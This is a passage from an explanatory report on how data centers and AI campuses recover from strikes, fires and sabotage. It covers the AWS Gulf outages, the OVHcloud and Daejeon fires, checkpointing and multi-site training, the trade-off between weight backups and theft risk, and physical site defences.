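In the UAE, the March strikes disabled two of the three zones, so recovery plans that allowed for the loss of only one failed. TeleGeography lists Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery app, among the businesses that reported outages. Careem restored its services by moving them to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. Customers with data only in the worst-hit UAE zone, or only in Bahrain when that region failed, had no working copy to move.

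CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain* concludes that customers need copies outside the region to protect against the loss of several zones. That is right, though a second copy in another UAE zone had some value, since AWS was still working on those zones in September. The customer would have had to wait at least six months for data that a copy in Europe could have provided in hours.

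### The Strasbourg fire

Two accidental fires are better evidence on recovery than the Gulf strikes, because their owners and investigators published far more detail.

A fire at OVHcloud's campus in Strasbourg on March 10, 2021, destroyed one building and four of the twelve rooms in another. Nobody was injured, but about 3.6 million websites were offline at the worst point. The alarm sounded in a power room at 12:35 a.m., and firefighters arrived at 12:59 and put the fire out at about 10 a.m. BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the official French accident investigation, found that the power rooms had fire detectors but no automatic extinguishing system.

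Firefighters could not work safely until OVHcloud's electricity was off, so all four buildings in use lost power, including one that the fire had not damaged. A customer with copies in two of the buildings could have lost access to both for days or weeks.

The fire affected about 120,000 services. OVHcloud's *Strasbourg datacentre* (2021) reports that 113,000 of them had fully recovered by April 23, just over six weeks after the fire. Smoke in a battery room on March 19 had forced the company to cut the power to two buildings again, delaying the restart by several days. Most data center fires are much less disruptive. Data Center Dynamics' *Clearing the smoke when fire strikes* gives an average downtime of 17.5 hours for other reported fires.

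A customer can regain service but still lose its data, because the replacement server may be empty. The online game Rust lost 25 servers and some of its players' saved progress, according to Behr, a journalist at the news site Digit. Many customers who lost data had not bought a backup. France Bati Courtage had, but OVHcloud stored its automatic backups in the same building as the originals. In 2025 an appeals court awarded France Bati Courtage €1,800.48, according to BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation*.

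### The Daejeon fire

On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out as workers were moving lithium-ion batteries at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon. It directly damaged 96 of the center's 647 computer systems. Staff shut down the other 551 to stop the fire from spreading, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. The shutdown disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards and the website families use to book cremations.

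The government had two more data centers, in Gwangju and Daegu, but Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 Daejeon systems had standby servers, and that none of the 96 destroyed systems did. A backup site is little help if engineers have to buy the servers and install the software after the fire.

Full recovery took 95 days. The government later raised its count of affected systems to 709, and half were working after three weeks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. By then engineers had restored 77.5 percent of the systems in the top grade of importance and about 40 percent of those in the fourth. The last three systems came back on December 29, and the government announced full recovery the next day. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days...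 Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* adds that parliament then approved 343.4 billion won (roughly $240 million) to improve disaster recovery and gradually move out of the ageing Daejeon center.

The worst loss was G-Drive, where officials at 74 agencies stored their work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup. A ministry source blamed the lack of a backup on the drive's size, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. This is a weak excuse, because a 10-gigabit connection could carry 858 terabytes in about eight days, and after that only new and changed files would need copying. The drive's slow storage would have lengthened the first copy but not necessarily prevented it.

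Most of the other data survived. Asia Business Daily reported that, according to the data center's director, backup data from the day of the fire was hard to recover but there was no other substantial loss. In effect, the government had a recovery point of about one day for most systems and none for G-Drive.

### When everyone moves at once

The fire destroyed 14,046 of OVHcloud's servers, and the company had 2,000 in stock that morning. OVHcloud builds its own servers, and its French factory doubled production from 1,500 a week to more than 3,000. Replacing the rest would have taken about eight weeks at the normal rate and about four at the higher one. A company that buys its servers from a manufacturer would have had to wait along with the manufacturer's other customers.

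Customers of a large cloud company can usually rent replacement servers in minutes, as long as the company has spare capacity. Suppose a company has five regions, each serving 80 customers with room for 100. If one region fails, its 80 customers exactly fill the 80 free places in the other four. If two fail, 160 customers compete for 60 places, and 100 have to wait.

AWS's Gulf regions were a small part of its business, so the rest of its network could probably absorb their customers with little trouble. Moving customers out of a much larger region would be harder, particularly those who need AI chips. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity already is. A customer with a warm standby at least has some servers running elsewhere. A customer that relies on backup and restore should find out whether it can reserve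 capacity, because many others will want the same machines in a regional disaster.

Some large organisations keep their emergency copy with a different cloud company. This protects them if a fault or a billing dispute locks them out of the first company's systems, though staff have to learn and maintain two sets of tools. It would help less against an attack if both companies' data centers were in the Gulf, since Iran threatened Microsoft and Google as well as Amazon.

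### Laws that keep data at home

Some countries require banks, hospitals or public bodies to keep their data within the country. TeleGeography writes that AWS customers under such rules could not legally move their data abroad after the strikes and had to endure the outage. It names no customer in that position, and regulators may have allowed exceptions, but a bank could hardly rely on getting one.

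Governments have good reasons for these rules. A foreign court might order a cloud company to hand over records, and a foreign government might cut off access during a dispute. Organizations in a large country can follow the rules and still keep their copies far apart. A hospital in Strasbourg, for example, can keep its second copy on the other side of France. But Bahrain is only about the size of New York City, and all of it was within range of Iranian missiles.

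Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to let public bodies use cloud services. It then moved important state records to data centers abroad. RUSI's analysts note that Ukraine kept expanding its digital public services under Russian attack, which they see as support for the argument that an international cloud can offer resilience that data centers in one country cannot.

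As a peacetime precaution, Estonia keeps copies of important state records in a "data embassy", a data center in Luxembourg. A 2017 agreement gives the data center legal protection similar to an embassy's. Estonia still controls the data, which removes much of the legal objection to copying it abroad. The arrangement depends, however, on a host that the country trusts and that accepts it may be storing something another state wants to destroy.

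Encryption can also ease the conflict. If a hospital encrypts its records before sending them abroad, a foreign court that seizes the copy can't read it without the key. But the hospital then has to protect the key as carefully as the records, because the copy abroad is useless if the only key was in the building that burned.

Whichever arrangement a country chooses, permission to copy data abroad has to come before the attack. In Bahrain, about a month passed between the first damage and the failure of the whole region, which gave customers some time to copy their data out. Customers whose data was in the worst-hit UAE zone had no warning.

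### Making a plan and testing it

The French data protection authority tells organisations to keep one backup at a distant site and one offline, and to test whether they can restore them, BTW Media notes. Organisations often skip the test because it takes staff away from other work and, if it goes badly, can interrupt a service that was running perfectly well. But a backup can be incomplete or unreadable for years without anyone noticing. A reasonable plan for the clinic would go like this:

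1. List every service and rank them by how soon patients would suffer without them.
2. Set a recovery time and a recovery point for each service.
3. Ask the provider where each copy is, down to the building or zone. Include encryption keys, passwords and software as well as records.
4. Put at least one copy where no single fire, flood or war could destroy it along with the original, and keep one copy offline.
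5. Arrange replacement computers in advance, and reserve them for any service that cannot wait.
6. Decide who can order a move and what should trigger it. In Bahrain, the failure of one zone was a good reason to leave, and customers who waited for a second failure were too late.
7. Hold a drill in which staff restore the service from the distant copy without using anything in the home region, including its login system. Time them, and check the restored records against the originals.
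8. Fix whatever went wrong, and repeat the drill at least once a year and after any major change to the software.

The drill may show that a target is unrealistic. Suppose the clinic has 10 terabytes of scans and expects to restore everything in four hours over a one-gigabit connection. The download alone takes at least 22 hours. The clinic could pay for a faster connection, or it could restore the appointment records first and the scans afterward.

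Data center operators need drills of their own. BEA-RI recommended that OVHcloud write and practise emergency procedures for its Strasbourg site, including steps to make the electrical equipment safe, so that firefighters could start work sooner.

Staff should also practise working without the system. When the Daejeon fire shut down South Korea's system for reporting infectious diseases, health officials took urgent reports by telephone and had online forms ready for less urgent diseases within a day. The outage lasted about a month. The forms recorded 3,913 cases of the diseases that officials later checked, compared with 4,098 in the official system once it was running again.

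## Can a large AI campus be backed up?

A company can copy an AI model to another site in minutes, but replacing the campus that trained it could take more than two years. A clinic that loses its data center mainly needs its records, since it can rent a few ordinary servers almost anywhere. An AI company with copies of all its files might still be unable to work, because few places have 100,000 spare GPUs.

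### Training and inference

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers. Inference is using the finished model to answer questions.

During training, GPUs usually process separate slices of the data, share their results, and then all update the model at the same time. Microsoft executive Mark Russinovich explains in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that if one part of this process is slow, the other chips sit idle. Companies have therefore packed training chips close together, so one fire or attack can stop the whole job. With cooling, 100,000 GPUs need about 150 megawatts. The Modern War Institute article gives 150,000 megawatts, apparently by mistake, since that would be 1.5 megawatts per chip.

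Inference needs much less coordination than training. A question occupies a small group of chips for a few seconds, and users' questions don't depend on each other, so a company can run the same model at many sites. Lee (2025) notes in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* that companies are building training sites in remote areas near power plants, while inference sites can be closer to cities.

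An attack on a training site would delay a future model, but people using the current one might not notice. An attack on an inference site could interrupt their work immediately, though other sites might take over. Some campuses do both, so a single attack could have both effects.

### What a checkpoint saves

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Companies need checkpoints even without the threat of attack, because chips fail often. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 100,000 has a failure about every five minutes. Engineers can then go back to the last checkpoint instead of starting again. But a fire could destroy both the chips and a checkpoint stored in the same building, so the company also needs a copy elsewhere.

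Suppose a company is training a model with two trillion parameters. The weights take up about 4 terabytes, at two bytes each. To continue training, the software also needs a more precise copy of the weights and some running averages, which bring the checkpoint to about 30 terabytes. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes a second, so it can send the checkpoint to another site in ten minutes.

If a company trains on 100,000 chips and sends a checkpoint off-site every six hours, a fire could destroy up to 600,000 chip-hours of work, or about 17,000 more if it started while the latest checkpoint was still on its way. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, 600,000 chip-hours cost $1.8 million. Without any off-site copy, a fire on the last day of a 100-day run could destroy 240 million chip-hours, worth $720 million.

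The campus is worth far more than the lost work. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that a 10-gigawatt network with about 3.7 million GPUs would cost $90 billion to build, plus about $150 billion for the racks of chips. That is about $65,000 per GPU, or $6.5 billion for 100,000 GPUs. The $1.8 million of lost work is about 0.03 percent of that.

### Replacing the machines

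Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between the grid and its customers, took an average of 128 weeks to arrive after being ordered. The units that connect power plants to the grid took 144 weeks. These averages come from a survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, cited in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The law firm Foley & Lardner dates the survey to the second quarter of 2025, so the figures are more than a year old. Analysts at the consultancy PwC said more recently that high-capacity units could take as long as four years to arrive (pv magazine, May 2026).

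The shortage may get worse. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that American supplies of transformers and other grid equipment could fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). The study also found that data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the shortage (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). If trade were disrupted, the shortfall in transformers would grow to 25 percent.

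A data center building takes about two years to construct, so a company that ordered a transformer on the day of the attack might finish the building before the transformer arrived. Some campuses generate their own electricity with gas turbines, which buyers also have to order early. Chevron ordered seven large turbines roughly two years before it signed the agreement to sell their electricity to Microsoft. That shows how far ahead buyers plan, but not how long a turbine ordered today would take to arrive. The wait for chips is harder to estimate because it depends on private contracts and on how many chips the manufacturer has already promised to other customers.

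If the campus in the example is out of action for 128 weeks, its owner loses the use of about 2.15 billion chip-hours, more than 3,500 times what it lost in work done since the last checkpoint. That is close to the worst case. The loss would be smaller if the attack spared the transformers or the owner diverted equipment from an unfinished campus, and the replacement chips would probably be newer and faster. But even a company with excellent backups could lose a year or more, which is why advocates of sabotage in an AI race think it could delay a rival.

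### Training at several sites

A company that trains a model across several sites far apart could lose one site and keep most of its machines. Companies have made a lot of progress on this kind of training since 2025, although mainly to find enough land and power.

Google trained Gemini across several sites with the chips still in lockstep, according to Lockwood's *multicluster training*. In 2025 the chip company Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. That October, Microsoft opened an AI data center in Atlanta and connected it to one in Wisconsin by dedicated fiber so the two could train the same model.

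Spreading a training run across distant sites need not slow it much if the links between them are fast enough. Epoch AI worked out how a 10-gigawatt run could use 23 sites along 4,800 km of fiber. The chips would spend about five seconds on each batch of data, and the sites would then exchange results in less than a quarter of a second. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, a 100-day run would take at most 105 days. Each link would have to carry about 30 times as much data as a large transatlantic cable, but the network would cost only about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

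This is a calculation, and nobody has trained a model at that scale this way. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus when they can get the power, because long links are one more thing that can fail and a scattered project needs more permits and more complicated software.

Spreading the chips across many sites doesn't necessarily make training harder to interrupt. If 23 sites each have a 0.1 percent chance of being destroyed in a year, the chance of losing at least one is about 2.3 percent. When the sites work in lockstep, losing one stops the others until engineers reorganise the job. But the company would still have 22 sites, each with a complete copy of the model, so it would be much better off than if it had lost one campus that held all its chips.

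*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that avoids the stoppage. The method divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. The software splits the model into 24 fragments and at each step sends one to a central program, which combines the versions from whichever learners have sent theirs and returns the result. A learner that fails misses some updates and catches up later.

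The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, which meant a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. The system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work with eight learners, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could drop failed chips. The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), compares the 88 percent with 27 percent, the figure for a conventional system that could not drop failed chips. The 58 percent figure is the fairer comparison. Models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on tests as conventionally trained ones.

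The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, far slower than the ones Epoch AI assumed. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization over slow links, but that doesn't mean four regions were faster than a single campus.

A two-trillion-parameter model is about 170 times larger, and the method may not work as well at that size. The newsletter Data Center Richness says the most tightly coordinated work on the largest models still needs enormous single facilities. The program that combines the fragments would also need a backup at another site. Software can't replace destroyed chips, so if a company lost one of four equal sites halfway through a 100-day run, the second half would take about 67 days instead of 50.

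### Moving inference to another site

Inference is easier to move. When a site fails, the software that directs traffic can send new questions to other sites that run the same model. Users whose answers were in progress have to ask again. The company also has to copy users' files and earlier conversations to the other sites in advance, as with any other customer data.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that inference works better close to its users. But a site 5,000 km away adds only about a twentieth of a second, which hardly matters for a written answer that already takes several seconds. The delay could matter more in a spoken conversation.

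The harder problem is finding enough chips. Suppose users send 10,000 questions a minute, and after an attack the remaining sites can answer only 9,000. The queue grows by 1,000 a minute, so after an hour 60,000 questions are waiting and a new one will take almost seven minutes to reach the front. The queue will keep growing until the company finds more chips or reduces demand. It could limit free accounts, postpone work that isn't urgent, or answer some questions with a smaller model that needs fewer chips. It should decide in advance which users get priority, so that hospitals, for example, don't wait behind casual users.

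A company that also trains models can use its training chips as a reserve for inference. Microsoft designed its new AI data centers for both, so it could pause training and use those chips to answer users. If an attack destroyed 50,000 inference chips, a company with 100,000 similar training chips elsewhere could replace them by giving up half its training capacity. Its next model would be late, but customers could still use the current one. A company that uses all its chips for inference has no such reserve and would have to rent replacements at the same time as everyone else affected by the attack.

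### More copies, more places to steal from

Keeping a backup copy of a model's weights protects them from fire but also gives thieves another place to steal them from. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, using only a small fraction of the computing power that training took.

Suppose, for illustration, that each place where a company keeps its weights has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of destruction and a 1 percent yearly chance of theft, and that these events are unrelated.

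| Places with a copy | Chance of losing every copy in a year | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | One in 1,000 | 1 percent |
| Two | One in a million | About 2 percent |
| Three | One in a billion | About 3 percent |

The second copy is probably worth the extra risk of theft, since it removes nearly all the danger of losing the model. A third copy reduces that danger only slightly more, but adds as much risk of theft as the second. A company might still want a third copy if one war could destroy the other two. The table also assumes that every place is equally secure. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect model weights, warns that thieves can get the weights from a less secure copy even if the rest of the system is well protected.

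The trade-off depends on whether the model is already in use. A company that serves a model from twenty sites has at least twenty copies of the weights, so one more in a guarded vault hardly changes the risk of theft. An unreleased model may exist in only one or two places, so its checkpoints most need an off-site copy, but another copy also adds the most to the risk of theft.

The third of RAND's five security levels should stop organised criminals and dishonest employees. It calls for model weights to be kept in a few centrally managed places. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, and no more than 20 people should be able to make one.

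RAND also suggests limiting how much data can leave the system where researchers work with the weights, such as to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. For the model in the example, that is 40 gigabytes. Four checkpoints a day come to almost 44 million gigabytes a year, so the company would need a separate, closely guarded link for backups. Executives could approve one backup site and let the software replace the old checkpoint there every six hours, instead of approving 1,460 checkpoints a year separately.

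At RAND's highest security level, which should withstand the most capable governments, security takes priority over keeping the service running. The rules also forbid any second way to recover a lost encryption key. This keeps out a thief who might exploit one, but if an attack destroyed the only key, the company could never read its backup. RAND's study is about theft and doesn't cover the loss of weights, so a company that followed it without a separate recovery plan could still be badly prepared for a fire.

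The know-how behind a model is harder to destroy than its weights, and harder to steal all at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A company that lost every copy of its weights could therefore retrain the model if it still had the chips and the data.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet meet its highest security level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed buildings that would meet it for inference, and said that companies could build them with proven technology. They would have limited outside connections, fixed software and strict rules on who could enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, and acknowledges that these restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses. The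 restrictions would also make it hard to move a model into one quickly, so an emergency service that relied on one building would need a second with the model already installed.

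## How can an operator protect a site?

An operator makes its most important security decisions before it has a building. It can add cameras to a finished data center within days, but it cannot move the building away from a busy road or out of range of a hostile army. The Security Industry Association, an American trade body, therefore advises in its *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) that security staff help choose the site before the operator buys land or signs a lease.

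### Choosing the site

Security staff can compare the dangers at each candidate site, including nearby military targets and natural hazards. A missile aimed at an air base might hit the data center next door. The American Security Project cites an analysis of 97 American data center markets that found 79 percent faced acute risks such as floods, extreme wind and wildfire. A remote site has more room around the building, but police and firefighters may take much longer to reach it.

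John Bekisz, the security consultant, told Jones that many operators also plan for car bombs. Clear ground around a building is a good defence because a blast weakens quickly as it spreads, but it takes up land. A building 200 metres square needs a 9-hectare plot to have 50 metres of clear ground on every side, and a 16-hectare plot to have 100 metres. The extra seven hectares may cost little in the countryside, but they may be unavailable in a city. Without them, an operator would have to rely on vehicle barriers and stronger walls and windows.

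Planning documents can put detailed drawings of a site on a public website before construction starts. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), a page of British government guidance, advises owners to talk to planning officials early so that sensitive details stay out of these documents. Residents don't need a plan of the alarm system to judge a project's noise and power use.

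### Delay and response

For attacks by force, NPSA recommends that operators deter, detect and delay the attacker. Visible security may persuade an attacker not to try. If it doesn't, sensors or guards should notice the attack early, and barriers should hold the attacker up until responders arrive. The basic test is therefore whether the delay after detection is longer than the time responders need. Delay before detection doesn't count, because responders aren't on their way yet.

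Suppose a site has sensors on the building's walls. Once they raise the alarm, the doors and inner barriers would delay an intruder for six minutes, but the police need ten minutes to arrive. The intruder would have four minutes alone with the equipment. The operator could reduce that time by detecting intruders earlier, delaying them longer or bringing responders closer.

| Remedy | Change | Delay after detection | Response time | Result |
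|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 minutes too late |
| Earlier detection | Sensors at the outer fence, five minutes from the building | 11 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute to spare |
| More delay | Stronger doors and an extra barrier | 12 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 minutes to spare |
| Closer responders | A trained team on site | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes to spare |

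Earlier detection is often the cheapest option because it lets the response begin during the five minutes an intruder already spends crossing the grounds. But animals and blowing rubbish can set off sensors at an outer fence, and guards who get ten false alarms a night will stop hurrying. Stronger doors don't cause false alarms, but they slow down the staff who use them every day and must never trap anyone in a fire. A team on site can also deal with accidents and trespassers, but it is expensive because staffing a single post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, the full-time work of more than four people before holidays and sickness.

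A site that passes the test on average figures with a one-minute margin could still fail to stop many intruders. If police response times were spread evenly between 6 and 14 minutes, the average would still be 10 minutes, but the police would arrive within 11 minutes only about 63 percent of the time. If the fence sensors also missed one intruder in ten, the site would stop only about 56 percent of intruders. With both the fence sensors and the stronger barriers, the delay would be 17 minutes, which is longer than even the slowest response.

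The test assumes that the attacker has to break in, so it is of little use against an employee with a valid badge or against a drone. To counter spying, NPSA instead recommends putting barriers, access controls and detection as close as possible to whatever needs protecting. A spy succeeds by going unnoticed, so detection matters more than delay. NPSA says this approach can also help against insiders.

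### What a secure perimeter costs

A security vendor said in Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* that fences, gatehouses, vehicle barriers and related measures can cost $5 million to $20 million even at smaller sites. Bekisz told the magazine that advanced security can take up to 5 percent of construction costs. The investment data company PitchBook (2026) put average construction costs in 2025 at about $10.7 million per megawatt, excluding the computers. At that price, 5 percent of the construction cost of a 100 MW data center would be about $54 million. The security estimates are rough and come from people who sell security or advise on it, but they suggest that protection on the ground is a small part of the cost of a large new site.

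The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs to spend at least $2 billion more than planned on cyber and physical defenses for AI infrastructure by 2030. A perimeter costs $5 million to $20 million per site, so $2 billion would pay for perimeters at 100 to 400 of the country's roughly 5,000 data centers if none of it went to cybersecurity. That could be enough if the money went to the largest sites.

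### Keeping a fire or blast from spreading

The layout of a site has to contain a fire, because fences and guards can't. At OVHcloud's Strasbourg campus, one fire required cutting the power to every building. If crews can safely cut the power to one building at a time, the others can keep running. Operators can also put batteries, where the Daejeon fire began, in a separate building or behind fire-resistant walls. Engineers should also plan where firefighting water will go, because the water caused some of the damage at AWS's Gulf sites.

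An operator should also separate spare equipment. Two generators should be in different rooms or at opposite ends of the site, with separate cables and fuel. More separation means longer cables and more places to guard, so the operator has to decide which equipment it can tolerate losing at the same time.

The British guide *Data centre security* suggests putting the building's machinery outside the data hall, the room that holds the servers, so that fewer technicians have to enter it. The operator then has to protect the machinery as carefully as the hall. The guide's questions for owners include whether they run the computer system that controls cooling and ventilation from a secure area, and whether that system shares a network with customers.

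### Power and cooling from outside

The Security Industry Association recommends that a site have several independent utility connections. Two connections from the same substation are not independent, so the operator has to ask the utility which substation supplies each one. Bloomberg Government reports that some operators have chosen to build their own substations. This puts the transformers behind a fence the operator controls, but the lines supplying them still cross land it does not own.

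The operator and the utility should agree in advance who will watch the lines, who will repair them, and which customers will get power back first. They could also share the cost of a spare transformer, since buyers of large new ones have waited more than two years. A spare is useful whether the original is lost to sabotage, a storm or a manufacturing fault. Ukraine's grid operator keeps two to three times the standard reserve of high-voltage equipment, according to Ukrainian News.

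Backup generators need fuel deliveries if the grid stays down. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW site would need about 600,000 litres a day, or twenty large tanker loads. An operator that expects to run for a week without the grid should have a contract for that fuel, and should check that the supplier hasn't promised the same tankers to another customer, such as a hospital. Sites that use water for cooling need a similar agreement with the water company, or their own storage.

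### Staff and contractors

Many of the insiders at a data center are contractors or customers' technicians, and the operator may hardly know them. *Data centre security* recommends the same checks for contractors as for employees, with stricter ones for riskier roles. Companies often hire contractors in a hurry and skip checks because the job is short. They may then renew the contract for years without checking the contractor.

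No US federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center, according to the American Security Project. Commercial clouds that hold federal systems have to follow separate physical security rules.

Screening for dangerous insiders tends to flag mostly innocent people because such insiders are rare. Suppose one of a site's 1,000 workers intends sabotage, and a monitoring system correctly flags that person but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag about 11 people, ten of them innocent. Managers who treated all 11 as suspects would do a lot of harm and might lose the trust of staff who would otherwise report a real problem.

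Controls that apply to everyone reduce this guesswork. Workers can enter only the rooms their jobs require, an employee escorts visiting technicians, and two people carry out any work that could stop the whole site. These rules also prevent honest mistakes, which are much more common than sabotage. Construction sites are harder to control because many subcontractors come and go before the permanent locks and cameras are in place. The arson in Meudon is a good reason to guard a site from the first day of construction.

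### Emergency plans that put people first

People should leave the building in a fire but will usually be safer in a shelter during an air attack. A plan with one alarm and one instruction could therefore send them to the wrong place. Staff need to be able to tell the fire alarm from the air-attack alarm and to practice responding to both. Visitors and contractors need the same instructions, and the operator needs an up-to-date list of who is inside.

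The shift manager should be able to order an evacuation without first asking head office or a customer. Locked doors should open from the inside without a badge, even if that weakens security for a while. Nobody should go back for equipment until the fire service or the authorities say it is safe. Waiting can prolong an outage, as it did after the first strikes in the UAE, but an operator with good copies of its data elsewhere can accept that delay more easily.

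In a war zone, the operator can also put fewer people at risk by running as much as possible remotely and postponing work that isn't urgent. It still needs enough guards and engineers for a long emergency. *Data centre security* asks owners whether they could sustain a response, and a team of six probably could not do so after working for 30 hours.

### What the guidance leaves out

Official guidance and industry standards are most useful for organising protection, but they rarely establish how much is enough. The Security Industry Association lists 12 principles, including overlapping layers of security and controls based on a formal risk assessment, but sets no measurable requirements. A site that could delay intruders for only two minutes might follow the principles as fully as one that could delay them for ten. The association intends to publish more detailed practices.

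Some of the advice also conflicts. The association recommends using fewer vendors and fewer brands of security equipment because this makes maintenance easier, while NPSA asks owners whether their supply chain is diverse enough to withstand disruption. If a company buys every lock from one manufacturer, one fault could affect them all. An operator could reasonably standardise most equipment and use different suppliers for the few systems that have to back each other up.

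Two widely used technical standards are more specific. The American standard TIA-942 rates data centers on four levels and covers location, construction, power, cooling, fire safety and security. Europe's EN 50600 series defines four protection classes, with tighter access rules for the more sensitive areas. These ratings help customers compare buildings, but a high rating is not evidence that a building would survive a missile.

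The US agency CISA publishes general security advice for critical infrastructure, including on insider threats. It had planned to study how a data center failure could spread to services such as healthcare, but that work stopped during a partial government shutdown. In April 2026 the head of an industry group told Bloomberg Government that he had heard little from the agency since.

Neither the association's principles nor NPSA's *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings* covers drones or missiles. The NPSA page suggests that customers ask what types of threat the operator designed its security to handle. In most countries, an honest operator would answer that it had planned for intruders, vehicles and fire, and that defence against an air force is up to the state.

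### Screens and concrete shelters

There is little public evidence on how shelters perform at data centers. The most relevant experience comes from Ukraine, which has spent several years protecting its electricity network from Russian drones and missiles.

Ukraine uses sandbags, netting and gabions (wire cages filled with stones) for lighter protection, and reinforced concrete around important equipment such as transformers for heavier protection. Combined with air defence, these measures have defeated some attacks, according to the IEA. Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that almost every concrete shelter had withstood hits from Shahed attack drones, in some cases up to 20 of them, UNN reported. Shmyhal has a reason to praise his own programme, but an independent expert also said in Komersant's *Ukraine's energy vulnerability* that six Shaheds had flown at a sheltered site one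 night and that it was still operating in the morning.

Each concrete shelter costs less than $3 million, about as much as one missile for a Patriot air defence system, Shmyhal said in remarks reported by RBC-Ukraine. He concluded that shelters are the better buy, since stopping one ballistic missile may take two or three Patriot missiles. This comparison overstates the case for shelters, because Ukraine designed them mainly against drones and each protects only one piece of equipment, while an air defence battery can protect everything in its area. Shmyhal says some shelters have survived missile hits too. The expert in Komersant, who preferred to buy spares, said Ukraine dropped a plan for stronger shelters against missiles because each would have cost three or four times as much as the equipment inside.

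In size, a large data center is more like a power station than a transformer. Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Oleksandr Kubrakov, said in 2024 that only air defence could protect facilities as big as thermal power plants (reported by LB.ua, 2024). An operator could put concrete around some outdoor equipment, but covering a whole campus would be far more expensive. Autonomy Global, a trade publication, also recommends cables and mesh as barriers against small drones, and notes that most such measures need no regulator's approval in the United States. These barriers would do little against a cruise missile.

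It is best to include shelters in the original design. Ukrainian engineers had to switch equipment off while they built shelters around it, which left people without power, so they did the work in stages. A data center already serving customers would face a similar problem.

Companies can also buy systems that detect drones. Suppliers told Forbes that counter-drone systems cost from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to the low millions. In the United States, only certain government agencies may jam or shoot down a drone, so a private company would mostly be paying for a warning. A warning could give staff time to take shelter, but it would not protect the building.

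### Going underground

Larry Hall, who sells bunkers in Kansas, told Jones that building a data center in a new underground bunker in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as building above ground. At that price, 100,000 square feet would cost at least $200 million before energy, cooling and servers. Old bunkers can be cheaper. The cheapest one Hall's company had priced was $45 million for 54,000 square feet, or about $830 per square foot.

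Hall expects an underground data center to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. For an AI company, the delay could cost more than the concrete. If it kept 50,000 chips out of use for a year, the lost computing would be worth about $1.3 billion at $3 per chip-hour, unless the company could run the chips elsewhere.

An underground building still depends on power, cooling and communications from outside, so an attack could stop its service for weeks even if its computers survived. That would be acceptable for an archive of irreplaceable records, but a payment system needs a second working site so that it can keep running. For most commercial customers, copying data to another region is cheaper than storing it underground and protects it from more kinds of disaster.

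Ukraine has finished one underground substation and started a second, its grid operator's chief executive said in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* reports that each costs tens of millions of dollars, and that the operator had spent about $300 million by the end of 2025 on concrete shields for more than half its transformers. A country that expects years of bombardment can justify these costs much more easily than a U.S. company can.

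### What the UAE has considered

The UAE originally planned to build its 5-gigawatt AI complex on a single 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi. After Iranian attacks, the complex will probably become a network of data centers across the country, people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Other likely changes included blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, drone and missile interceptors, and electronic jamming.

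Reuters could not find out what the changes would cost, how long they would take or how close officials were to a decision. The first gigawatt was expected to go ahead on the original site with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review. Both accounts may be true, since G42 could keep building the first phase while the government reconsiders the rest.

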